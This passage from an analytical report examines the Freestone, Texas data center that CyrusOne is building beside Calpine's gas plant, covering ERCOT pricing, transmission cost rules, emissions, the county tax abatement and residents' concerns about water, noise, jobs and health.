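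A better argument is that existing plants have unused hours. Howland reported in August that Dominguez called existing plants the "bedrock" of supply for data centers. On the company's May call, Constellation argued that using them more would benefit customers over time. At its summer capacity, Freestone could produce about 9.0 million megawatt-hours in a year without stops, but it has recently produced about 6.0 million:

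9.0 million − 6.0 million = 3.0 million MWh unused

Phase 1 would need 2.7 million megawatt-hours a year if it averaged 80% of its maximum demand. In theory, the plant could generate almost all of that during hours when it would otherwise be idle, though maintenance would take up some of those hours. It could not supply the second phase this way as well.

However, the plant's unused hours fall mostly when power is cheap and plentiful, while the data center also runs at the peak. Running the plant more can therefore replace the energy that CyrusOne uses over a year, but not the capacity it uses on the hottest evening. Curtailment covers part of that shortfall, because ERCOT can switch the data center off before cutting power to ordinary customers.

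The last argument is that higher prices will bring new plants. Whether they will depends on how the Texas market pays generators.

### How added demand moves prices

ERCOT runs an energy-only market, where generators earn money by selling electricity and reserves and get no separate payment for having capacity available. ERCOT accepts the cheapest offers first, and in a simple case the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for everyone. The table shows invented offers for one hour.

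| Plants | Capacity (MW) | Offer per MWh | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and nuclear | 40,000 | $0 | 40,000 |
| Efficient gas plants | 25,000 | $22 | 65,000 |
| Older gas plants | 10,000 | $35 | 75,000 |
| Peaking plants | 5,000 | $60 | 80,000 |

If demand is 60,000 MW, the price is $22, and adding 380 MW does not change it. If demand is 64,800 MW, adding 380 MW pushes it beyond what the efficient plants can supply, and the price rises to $35 for all buyers. If demand is 79,800 MW, adding 380 MW pushes it 180 MW above total supply.

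Net metering at Freestone would not change the result. Calpine would offer the market 380 MW less from an efficient plant, while demand on the grid would stay at 64,800 MW. The cheaper plants could then supply only 64,620 MW, so the price would still be $35.

The real market has many more offers, so the price rises in smaller steps. Suppose that each extra 1,000 MW raises the price by $1 per megawatt-hour. The first phase would then add $0.38 per megawatt-hour, or about $25,000 an hour across 65,000 MW of demand. That is about three times the hourly cost of 380 MW of electricity at $22 per megawatt-hour. Customers on fixed-price contracts would not pay the increase immediately, but their next contract might reflect it.

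Constellation's executives expect electricity prices to rise if enough new load arrives. The company's many other plants would then earn more, so its interests differ from those of the customers whose reliability it promises to protect.

When reserves run low, ERCOT's market rules raise the price above the offer of the last plant needed to meet demand, to reward plants that run when the grid needs them most. Until December 2025, the rules did this through a charge called the Operating Reserve Demand Curve (ORDC). McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, showed that this shortage pricing had become small.

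| Year | Hours with a shortage charge | Average over all hours, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | $7.46 |
| 2022 | 1,458 | $6.94 |
| 2023 | 773 | $1.27 |
| 2024 | 161 | $0.25 |
| 2025 | 57 | $0.02 |

McDonald, who directs the market monitor's work in ERCOT, attributed these results to a surplus of supply. Reserves that could respond immediately to a failure averaged more than 11,000 MW in 2025, compared with about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022. Most of the increase came from solar plants and batteries. He also noted that electricity prices rose only 13.8% in 2025, although natural gas prices rose 61%.

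ERCOT disputes this measure of reserves. It argues that solar and wind output varies and that batteries run down, so the grid needs more reserves than before. McDonald answered that shortages would have become more common if these risks were large, but they became much rarer. His evidence is persuasive for 2025, but it doesn't show how the market would cope with tens of thousands of megawatts of new data centers.

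The surplus helps CyrusOne's case today but weakens the argument that prices will bring new plants. The full cost of wholesale power in 2024 was $34 per megawatt-hour, according to McDonald (2025), in *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) 2024 State of the Market Report*. The 13.8% rise takes it to about $39 in 2025. An efficient gas plant needs about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, which cost about $21 at the 2025 gas price:

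$39 − $21 = $18 per MWh

A new plant at Dominguez's estimated cost would need to earn about $43 after fuel if it ran 80% of the time. It could earn more than the average by running only when prices were high, but it would then have fewer hours to recover its cost. At 2025 prices, few investors would build one without a long-term contract or public support.

Higher prices would not bring new supply quickly either. In another report, which Utility Dive summarized in August, Ascend Analytics said that turbine shortages, development times of several years and slow grid connections were holding back new supply. Ascend also found that the energy-only market no longer gives investors enough certainty about revenue. ERCOT shares some of this concern. Collins warned that low revenues in 2025 might threaten long-term supply.

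In June, ERCOT's board adopted a rule that lets it contract for extra capacity in areas with urgent needs, in case the market responds too slowly (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT would first use the rule in Far West Texas, where demand from the oil fields has grown faster than the power lines. Freestone is not in that area.

### Who pays for the power lines

Customers also share the cost of the transmission network under a method called four coincident peak (4CP). ERCOT finds the interval of highest demand in each month from June to September and measures how much electricity each local utility's customers used in those four intervals. The power company NRG (2025) explained in comments to the PUCT that the costs are then divided first among the utilities and then among each utility's customer classes.

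Suppose the network costs $5 billion a year and demand at the four peaks averages 80,000 MW. Each megawatt then costs $62,500, and a 380 MW data center at full load would pay $23.75 million a year. If it switched off for those four short intervals, it would pay nothing and other customers would cover its share.

The Freestone data center might avoid the charge without switching off, because in summer the plant would normally be exporting power at the peaks and the settlement meter would show no demand from the site. The data center still relies on the public lines whenever the plant fails, and those lines have to carry power from elsewhere to replace what it takes from Freestone. CyrusOne could argue, however, that it is not using the lines during the peaks.

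The energy advocacy group Life:Powered (2026) estimated that planned high-voltage lines costing about $32 billion in total could add more than $3 billion a year to transmission charges. It attributed the new lines mainly to industrial demand and to congestion caused by wind and solar power.

SB 6 required the PUCT to review how it divides these costs. K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026) describes the commission staff's draft recommendations, which included counting more peaks and charging large loads for part of the wider grid upgrades. Webb's *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* (2026) reports that the staff presented a plan for minimum charges on large users on 7 May, probably the day of the Freestone approval. A month later, the governor told regulators to shield other customers from the cost of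 data center projects, according to Law360's *Abbott Wants Ratepayer Protections From Data Center Costs*.

The formal proposal followed in July. In its *Proposal for Publication* (2026), the Public Utility Commission of Texas set out these changes:

- Twelve monthly peaks, each measured over 30 minutes, would replace the four summer peaks.
- Large loads would pay for a minimum demand for 20 years, starting when the grid capacity is available, even if they don't use it.
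- Utilities could no longer include the cost of connecting new transmission-level customers in the rates that everyone pays.

The minimum charge would matter more for data centers than the number of peaks, because a customer could no longer avoid it by switching off during the peaks. Masum (2026) notes in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that the customer's contracted peak demand would set the minimum. At Freestone, the charge would depend on how much backup grid power the data center contracts for. Based on the example above, it would be about $24 million a year for 380 MW, but it could be close to zero if the rule counted only the site's net demand.

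Masum also identifies a gap in the proposal. A data center would pay for the wires and substation work that connect it, but everyone might still pay to strengthen lines farther away. The commission asked for comments on whether to count such upgrades as connection costs when a batch study finds that a particular load needs them.

The July proposal would have used large loads' connection fees to reduce the transmission costs that customers share, but the commission dropped the non-refundable fee in September, DiGangi reported. Developers' forfeited deposits could still reduce those costs.

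The method of counting peaks would make only a small difference to households, whose bills depend more on the total cost of the grid than on the formula for dividing it. REPAIR, a group of electricity retailers, calculated in its *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates* that moving to twelve peaks would save a residential customer $16.73 a year, while moving to six would cost $4.82 more. By comparison, Oncor's 2025 rate request would have added $7.90 a month, or about $95 a year, to an average household bill. Lloyd Gosselink's *Agency Highlights* reports that the parties later settled in principle and that Oncor had blamed "hyper-growth" in its territory for the request. That growth includes far more than data centers.

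If the Navarro County Electric Cooperative serves the site, ERCOT would count the data center's minimum demand toward the cooperative's share of transmission costs under the July proposal. The PUCT can't set the cooperative's retail rates, so the cooperative would need its own contract or tariff to keep its other members from paying the added cost.

Whether a cooperative must have any role is also disputed. The Texas Register (2026) records that an association of Texas cooperatives wanted generators to sell the power to the local cooperative, which would resell it to the data center. Calpine argued that the PUCT could approve an arrangement without the cooperative as retail supplier. The PUCT left the question to be decided case by case.

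SB 6 requires the new cost rules by 31 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. The ban on sharing connection costs would apply only to agreements signed after the rules take effect, so it may not cover Freestone's first phase.

### What Constellation has added in Texas

Constellation's main new plant in Texas is Pin Oak Creek, the 460 MW peaking plant next to Freestone. With every unit running and the data center's first phase at full load, the two plants together could send the grid 1,112 MW in summer, slightly more than Freestone alone could send before the data center. With both phases at full load, they could send 732 MW.

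Calpine started building Pin Oak Creek more than two years before the companies announced the Freestone agreement, so it did not build the plant for this deal. On the May call, Dominguez credited Calpine with starting the work before Constellation bought the company. Texas would therefore probably have had both plants' full 1,492 MW without the data center, and that is the right baseline for measuring the data center's effect.

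Constellation lost more capacity by selling the Brazos Valley plant than it added with Pin Oak Creek, but the sale did not change the supply available to Texans. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Constellation on Sale of Natural Gas Power Plant in ERCOT* (2026) lists Brazos Valley at 606 MW.

*Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in November Constellation was still promoting contracts that pair existing plants with new capacity. Such a contract with CyrusOne would address much of the objection to the Freestone deal.

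### Energy, gas and carbon dioxide

At full load all year, the first phase would use 3.33 million megawatt-hours (3.33 terawatt-hours, or TWh). The table converts this into gas burned and carbon dioxide emitted, assuming 7 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour, which is typical for a combined-cycle plant of Freestone's age. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so each megawatt-hour produces about 0.37 tonnes.

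| Data center use | Electricity (TWh a year) | Gas (billion cubic feet) | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 at 80% | 2.66 | 18 | 0.99 |
| Phase 1 at full load | 3.33 | 22 | 1.24 |
| Both phases at 80% | 5.33 | 36 | 1.98 |
| Both phases at full load | 6.66 | 45 | 2.47 |

The Phase 1 figure at 80% is roughly the yearly emissions of 215,000 American cars. The figure leaves out gas that escapes from wells and pipelines. Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps much more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. If 1% of the gas leaked on the way to the plant, the leak would add the equivalent of about 0.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, based on methane's warming effect over a century.

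### Attributed and added emissions

The table gives the emissions attributed to the data center, the emissions from generating the electricity it uses. These can differ widely from added emissions, which are the difference between what power plants emit with the data center and what they would have emitted without it.

By the same calculation, Freestone would emit about 2.2 million tonnes a year at its recent output. If Calpine did not run the plant any harder, that total would stay the same after the data center opened. CyrusOne's share would be attributed emissions, and any increase would occur at the other plants that replaced the power Freestone no longer exported. For Phase 1 at 80% load, the increase would depend on which plants those were.

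| Source of the extra electricity | Added carbon dioxide (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Wind or solar power that would otherwise go to waste | 0 |
| Freestone or another combined-cycle plant | 0.99 |
| A peaking plant using 10 million Btu per MWh | 1.4 |
| A coal plant emitting 1 tonne per MWh | 2.7 |

The source of the extra power would change from hour to hour. Gas plants often meet extra demand in Texas, so about 1 million tonnes is a reasonable first estimate of the emissions. Over a longer period, emissions could fall if the demand led companies to build wind, solar and battery projects, or rise if it kept old coal plants open.

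The estimate also assumes that the data center would not otherwise exist. If CyrusOne would otherwise have built it elsewhere on the Texas grid, choosing Freestone would add almost no emissions. If the alternative was an off-grid site with less efficient turbines, choosing Freestone could cut emissions by about 0.4 million tonnes a year.

### CyrusOne's 2030 pledge

CyrusOne has pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030, balancing the emissions it counts with reductions or removals elsewhere. If the first phase fills as planned, it will be running by then, and about a million tonnes of emissions a year will be attributed to its electricity. The February announcement includes no purchase of carbon-free power.

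In a leased data center, the tenant's servers use most of the electricity. Depending on the lease and the accounting method, the landlord may count the emissions from that electricity as its own or as emissions from its customers' activities. CyrusOne could therefore meet a pledge that covers only its own operations while most of the site's emissions appear in the tenant's accounts.

CyrusOne or its tenant could also buy carbon-free electricity from Constellation's nuclear plants. The manufacturer W. L. Gore has such an agreement for about 110,000 megawatt-hours a year, matched to its use hour by hour. Gore (2025) estimated that the agreement would reduce its carbon footprint by 33,000 tonnes. Phase 1 at 80% load would need about 24 times as much electricity as Gore's agreement covers.

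Such a purchase could reduce the reported emissions to almost nothing while Freestone burned the same amount of gas. If the nuclear plant would have run anyway, the purchase would mainly change which customer can claim its output. It would reduce actual emissions only if the money kept a reactor open or paid for new carbon-free generation. Carbon offsets, similarly, reduce emissions only if they pay for cuts that would not have happened otherwise. At an assumed $10 a tonne, offsetting Phase 1's emissions would cost about $10 million a year, well below the lowest premium that Constellation's figures imply for the power.

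## The county's tax deal and the residents' objections

In December 2025, Freestone County created a tax zone for the data center's first phase. The terms included a payment of $850,000 a year for ten years in place of ordinary county property tax. CyrusOne then asked for a tax deal on the second phase but withdrew the request in June 2026, after two crowded public meetings. The company can still build that phase, but the county lost its chance to set conditions on it, because Texas counties have little power over private construction beyond what they can negotiate through tax deals.

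### What a Texas county can control

A Texas city can use zoning to keep a data center out of a neighborhood, but a county has only the powers that the state gives it, which don't include general zoning. Martinez, Tauber and colleagues (2026), in *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*, counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, nearly half of them on land outside any city.

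A commissioners court, which is not a court of law, governs Freestone County. It consists of four commissioners and the county judge, Lloyd Lane, who presides. The court approves changes to land plats, agreements on the use of county roads, and rules on flood damage. These powers affect how a developer builds, but rarely whether it can build. CyrusOne's project page overstates the county's powers when it mentions review through "local planning, zoning, stormwater, and building permitting processes".

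Some residents wanted the county to pause the project for a year or two. Hill County had just tried a pause, with its commissioners voting 3–2 in May to stop new data centers, power plants and large battery projects outside its cities, although the county attorney warned that they might lack the authority (Texas Public Radio, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026). The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court. Hill County dropped the pause on 4 June and adopted a checklist for developers instead (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026).

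The retreat left the legal question open. Robert Paterson, a planning professor at the University of Texas, had told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state had no good test case. He thought Hill County had a fairly strong legal position because its pause had an end date and a public health purpose. Texas Scorecard reported that two state lawmakers took the opposite view in a February letter urging the attorney general to investigate counties that tried such pauses. Lane told residents that Freestone County had no authority to stop CyrusOne. That is the cautious reading of the law, and a county that tested it would probably have to pay for a lawsuit.

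### How a reinvestment zone and an abatement work

A tax abatement gives the county something to trade. The rules are in the Texas Legislature's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act*, and the procedure has four main steps:

1. The county adopts guidelines for abatements and a resolution to take part.
2. After a public hearing, the commissioners designate the land as a reinvestment zone.
3. The county notifies the other local bodies that tax the same property.
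4. The county and the owner sign an agreement, which can last up to ten years.

The agreement lowers the owner's tax bill by exempting part of the value that the owner adds to the property. Creating the zone does not by itself change anyone's tax bill. Because the agreement is a contract, it can include conditions that the county could not impose by law, such as limits on noise. If the owner breaks the agreement, the county can usually recover the tax it gave up.

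Freestone County had used the procedure before. In June 2025 it created its tenth zone, for an $88 million solar project (Freestone County Times, 2025).

A county abatement reduces only county tax. Texas school districts cannot grant abatements under this law, so the first phase will owe school tax on its full taxable value. Much of that money will replace state aid instead of enlarging the local school budget, because Texas gives a district less aid as its property wealth rises. The district keeps the part of the tax that repays its construction bonds. Other taxing bodies, such as a hospital district, can decide for themselves whether to grant abatements.

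### The Phase 1 terms

The commissioners unanimously approved Reinvestment Zone Number 12 on 3 December 2025 for C1 Freestone, LLC, a CyrusOne affiliate. The Freestone County Times misprinted the year as 2026, but it gave the day as Wednesday, which is right only for 2025. The zone covers 507 acres near the plant, almost exactly the size of the plant's own site. Two of the new buildings have the addresses 1354 and 1360 FM 488, close to the plant's 1366, so the zone may be mostly former Calpine land.

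The newspaper reported a minimum investment of $600 million in the initial stage and a payment in lieu of taxes of $850,000 a year for ten years, or $8.5 million in total. Texas counties express their tax rates in cents per $100 of value. On the minimum investment, the payment is equivalent to a rate of about 14 cents:

$850,000 ÷ $600 million × $100 = $0.142

Rural Texas counties usually charge much more than that. The table shows the ordinary tax at three illustrative rates, for the minimum investment and for the $1.5 billion that CyrusOne now plans to spend on three buildings.

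| County rate per $100 | Yearly tax on $600 million | Yearly tax on $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | $1.8 million | $4.5 million |
| 40 cents | $2.4 million | $6.0 million |
| 50 cents | $3.0 million | $7.5 million |

At a 40-cent tax rate, the county would give up about $1.55 million a year on the minimum investment. If the payment stayed at $850,000 for the larger project, it would give up $5.15 million a year. These figures are based on construction cost. Taxable value is often lower and falls as equipment ages, whereas the payment is fixed.

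The cost to the county depends on whether $850,000 is the whole payment or only a minimum. In Jack County, northwest of Fort Worth, CyrusOne has proposed an agreement that combines a guaranteed yearly payment with a percentage of the normal tax. CyrusOne told residents that it had cut the abatement from 30% to 15% after a public meeting on 28 May, so it would pay 85% of county tax from the start. On $600 million of taxable value, at a rate of 40 cents per $100, that would be $2.04 million a year, more than twice the reported Freestone payment. If the Freestone agreement has a similar percentage clause, the county will collect more than $850,000.

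The tenant's computers could bring the county more tax revenue than the buildings. The newspaper reported that real property investment could pass $2 billion and that the tenant's servers and chips might double the total. If the abatement does not cover the tenant's property, $2 billion of servers taxed at 40 cents per $100 of value would bring the county $8 million in the first year, though servers lose value quickly.

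Only a few of the conditions are known, and only secondhand. Govly's *Comm. Court Video 06-17-2026 Part 1* (2026), a summary of a county meeting, mentions minimum job creation and environmental protections. It gives no job number and describes the proposed zone as a tax increment financing zone, which is a different arrangement, so it is weak evidence for the details. The signed agreement would show the actual conditions. Haskell County has posted its own abatement agreement with a data center owner on its website.

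CyrusOne also gave the county $1.2 million for public safety. The commissioners accepted the money on 30 December, according to the Freestone County Times, less than four weeks after they approved the zone. About $900,000 was for radios that would let the sheriff's office and other first responders talk to each other, and $300,000 for the Southern Oaks volunteer fire department, according to Citizen Portal's *CyrusOne pledges $1.2 million to Freestone County for public safety* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting. The gift is worth about 17 months of the yearly payments.

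### From land clearing to the June meetings

Land clearing had begun by 7 January 2026, a month before Constellation announced the power agreement. The Freestone County Times (2026) reported that residents were already complaining to the commissioners about noise, light, water, flooding, land values and the use of incentives to win the county over. In February, one participant in a commissioners' discussion said the county wanted to tour a data center and "see some numbers", according to another AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Commissioners debate solar farms and data centers’ impact on county tax base* (2026).

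The second phase drew much larger crowds. On 13 May, the county published notice of a hearing on a new reinvestment zone for the 218.1 acres that CyrusOne was buying across the road.

So many people came to the commissioners' meeting on 3 June that the county moved it to a bigger courtroom. The Freestone County Times (2026) reported that about 15 of them spoke about the data center. The commissioners could not reply because the subject was not on the agenda, so Lane called a special meeting for the following week.

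CyrusOne held its groundbreaking the next day, 4 June. Lane and the mayor of Fairfield attended, along with representatives of Calpine and the builder, Rogers-O'Brien Construction. The ceremony was for the first phase, which already had its tax deal, but the timing must have looked bad to residents who had just asked for a pause.

On 10 June, three CyrusOne representatives gave a presentation and about 30 residents responded. The argument grew heated enough for the sheriff to step in. Several residents complained that they had heard about the project too late. The Freestone County Times (2026) pointed out that it had printed a public notice before the first abatement hearing, but few people read legal notices, so these residents may have missed it.

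The commissioners mostly defended the project. Clyde Ridge said CyrusOne had kept to the terms of the first agreement. Will McSwane said the project would let the county build a new jail and a new school without raising taxes. The reported payment of $8.5 million over ten years is too small to fund both buildings alone, and the school district, not the county, builds schools. His claim is more plausible if he was also counting school taxes, taxes on the tenant's equipment, and the full county tax due after the tenth year.

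The county had planned its hearing and vote for 17 June. Lane instead told a packed courtroom he had heard from the county's outside lawyer that CyrusOne no longer wanted an abatement for Phase 2. The court canceled the hearing but still let 15 to 20 people speak. Lane also mentioned talk of three more data centers coming to the county.

Construction of the first phase continued. On 4 August, CyrusOne's affiliate registered interior work on a second building, DFW20C, with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The size, cost and dates match those for DFW20B. Both registrations list the tenant as "Not Assigned".

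### Why withdrawal ended the county's leverage

Lane said of the second phase, "We can't hold them to anything" (Freestone County Times, 2026). He reasoned that CyrusOne needs the county's consent for a tax break but not for the buildings. Without an abatement, the county has no contract through which to enforce promises about sound, lighting or hiring. State and federal environmental law and the agreement for the first phase still apply.

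The county gains money from the withdrawal if CyrusOne builds the second phase, because without an abatement the company will owe the full county tax from the start. On another $600 million of taxable value, at 40 cents per $100, that would be $2.4 million a year instead of a payment like the $850,000 for Phase 1. The withdrawal gave residents who objected to the tax break what they wanted, but it also removed the easiest way to get the limits on the project that some residents had sought.

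CyrusOne has not publicly explained its decision, but it may have cared more about avoiding delay than about saving tax. On the same assumptions, an abatement like the first one would save it $15.5 million over ten years. If capital costs CyrusOne 8% a year, a one-year delay to a $600 million investment already under way would cost $48 million. The two-year pause that one resident requested would have cost about six times what the abatement would save.

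A county can win concessions while a company still wants a tax break, as Jack County did with CyrusOne. Besides halving the abatement, CyrusOne tripled its promised support for emergency services to $1.5 million. The proposed agreement also covers sound limits, screening, road repairs and local hiring, and lets the county recover the abated taxes if CyrusOne breaks its commitments.

Refusing an abatement is a weaker tool because it makes a project more expensive but still lets the developer build if it is willing to pay the full tax. Commissioners in neighboring Leon County rejected Crusoe's initial application for an abatement in July (Graves, 2026, *Leon County commissioners reject initial tax break application for Crusoe Technologies*).

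### Water

Residents feared that the data center would drain local wells. CyrusOne answered that each building would use about 1,000 gallons a day. The newspaper's summary said this water was for the cooling system, but CyrusOne's letter to Jack County residents lists 1,100 gallons per building for restrooms, sinks and cleaning, and no regular supply for cooling. The letter's version makes more sense, because 1,000 gallons a day is 25 gallons for each of 40 employees, which is reasonable for a workplace.

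Three buildings would use about 3,000 gallons of water a day, or 1.1 million gallons a year. The January estimate of 1,150 gallons a day, which the county was told equals the use of about four family homes, probably covers one building. If so, the first phase would use as much water as 10 to 12 homes. CyrusOne compares a data center with a grocery store, which it says uses 2,000 to 5,000 gallons a day. Three buildings would fall within that range, while one would use less.

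These figures depend on the cooling design. A closed loop carries heat from the servers to outdoor equipment, where fans blow air across coils, and the same water then returns to the building. Many other data centers evaporate water to remove the heat, which takes about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram. If Freestone's first phase removed all its heat that way at full load, it would need:

380 MJ/s ÷ 2.4 MJ/kg ≈ 158 kg/s ≈ 3.6 million gallons a day

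The residents' fear is therefore reasonable for some data centers but mistaken for the design CyrusOne describes. However, air cooling generally uses more electricity, and the fans make noise.

The loop also needs an initial fill of about 40,000 gallons, according to the February meeting summary. CyrusOne plans to truck in the water, which would fill roughly eight large tankers. CyrusOne's page describes the treated water in the loop as "99.999% water", which is unlikely to be literally true because it would make the water purer than ordinary tap water. More importantly, CyrusOne says the loop discharges nothing in normal operation. This is how such systems work, though leaks and maintenance can still release fluid.

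CyrusOne's water figures do not cover construction. Sam Anderson, a local precinct chair, told the commissioners in May that building the data center could use 2.5 to 5 million gallons of water a month, according to Citizen Portal's *Precinct chair warns Freestone County commissioners* (2026). He gave no source for that estimate, which is at least 27 times the expected use of the three finished buildings. Builders do need water for concrete and dust control, so a reliable estimate of construction use is still needed.

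Generating the electricity may use far more water than the data center itself does. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. At that rate, supplying the first phase at 80% load would evaporate about 1.5 million gallons a day. If the Freestone plant would have generated the same power anyway, its water use would not rise.

### Noise

CyrusOne told the county that the data center would typically produce 45 to 55 decibels, no louder than normal speech. The comparison is fair, but the figure means little without the distance from the site. In open country, sound from a compact source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so 55 decibels at 500 feet would be about 43 at 2,000 feet. A steady hum of 43 decibels would be easy to hear on a quiet rural night, when the background can be near 30, but the gas plant already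 makes some noise at this site.

The noise limits that CyrusOne has offered in Jack County, 65 decibels at nearby homes by day and 55 at night, are higher than its noise estimate for Freestone. An increase of ten decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, and most people hear it as roughly twice as loud. Companies normally guarantee a limit somewhat above the noise they expect, but residents can enforce only the guaranteed limit, and only through the county.

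CyrusOne promises on its page that sound at Freestone will meet "applicable state and local requirements". That promise is weak where a county has no noise limit of its own. The state's disorderly conduct law presumes that a noise is unreasonable only if it exceeds 85 decibels after an officer has given a warning.

The commissioners measured the sound themselves at a finished CyrusOne data center in Allen, a Dallas suburb, that is supposed to be nearly identical. McSwane said their readings were "well under the limit", and Ridge said neighbors had described it as just another building. These measurements are better evidence than the company's presentation because the commissioners took them themselves. But their reported remarks don't include the readings, distances or times of day, and a suburb has more background noise than the countryside around Fairfield. McSwane's mention of a limit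 suggests that the Phase 1 agreement may contain one.

A noise limit for the first phase would be harder to enforce once the second was running. Two equally loud sources at the same distance are together three decibels louder than one alone, and CyrusOne could argue that the extra sound came from the second-phase buildings, which no agreement covers.

### Jobs

CyrusOne expects 40 permanent jobs per building, or 120 across the first three buildings. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours. If all 40 employees worked in shifts, about nine would be in each building at any time.

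The company promises on its page that the campus will have "hundreds" of permanent employees once it is fully operational. At 40 per building, that would take at least five buildings. If the second phase has three buildings, like the first, the total would be 240 employees. Anderson, who opposes the project, predicted a similar number, 150 to 250, but he and the company disagree on whether those jobs justify the disruption and the tax break.

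At a county tax rate of 40 cents, the abatement would cost about $13,000 a year for each of the first 120 jobs if the project met only the minimum investment. For the $1.5 billion project, it would cost about $43,000 a year per job if the payment did not rise. CyrusOne funds a scholarship of at least $10,000 a year at Texas State Technical College and promises to give local workers priority, but neither commitment guarantees a number of local hires.

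A projection can also be much higher than the contractual minimum. CyrusOne projects 100 jobs at a planned data center in Illinois, while a state document sets a minimum of 25 full-time jobs (Raju, 2026, *The most well-staffed data center in Illinois?*). The minimum in the Freestone agreement would therefore be a better guide to what the county can enforce than the 40 jobs per building in the presentation.

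### Health, air and property values

Some of the health claims at the June meetings had no support. One speaker said emissions from data centers cause "blue baby syndrome", a condition in which an infant's blood carries too little oxygen. Its best-known environmental cause is nitrate in drinking water, usually from fertilizer or sewage, not air pollution. The claim may come from eastern Oregon, where critics have accused data centers of worsening nitrate pollution because evaporative cooling, unlike closed-loop cooling, concentrates nitrate already in the water.

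Other residents said that infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, harms humans and wildlife. They offered no evidence, and controlled experiments with simulated wind turbine infrasound have found no effect on people's sleep or health. Audible noise at night can disturb sleep, and people often complain of low-frequency hums near large fans. The usual decibel scale gives low frequencies little weight, so a site can meet its limit and still produce an annoying hum. A separate low-frequency limit would address that complaint better than the figures CyrusOne has given.

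The backup generators are a better-founded health concern. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. CyrusOne says it will run its generators mainly for tests and emergencies, with modern emissions controls. They could also run when ERCOT orders the data center off the grid. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) told a Texas House committee in August that some data centers get permits for only part of their equipment at a time. This can keep them classified by the state as minor sources of pollution, which can start construction without public notice.

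Residents also worried about land values. In Jack County, CyrusOne cited a 2023 George Mason University study of thousands of home sales in Northern Virginia that found no consistent evidence that data centers lowered prices. Northern Virginia is wealthy and densely built, with strong demand for housing, so the study is much weaker evidence for a ranch in Freestone County, where buyers may be paying partly for quiet and dark skies.
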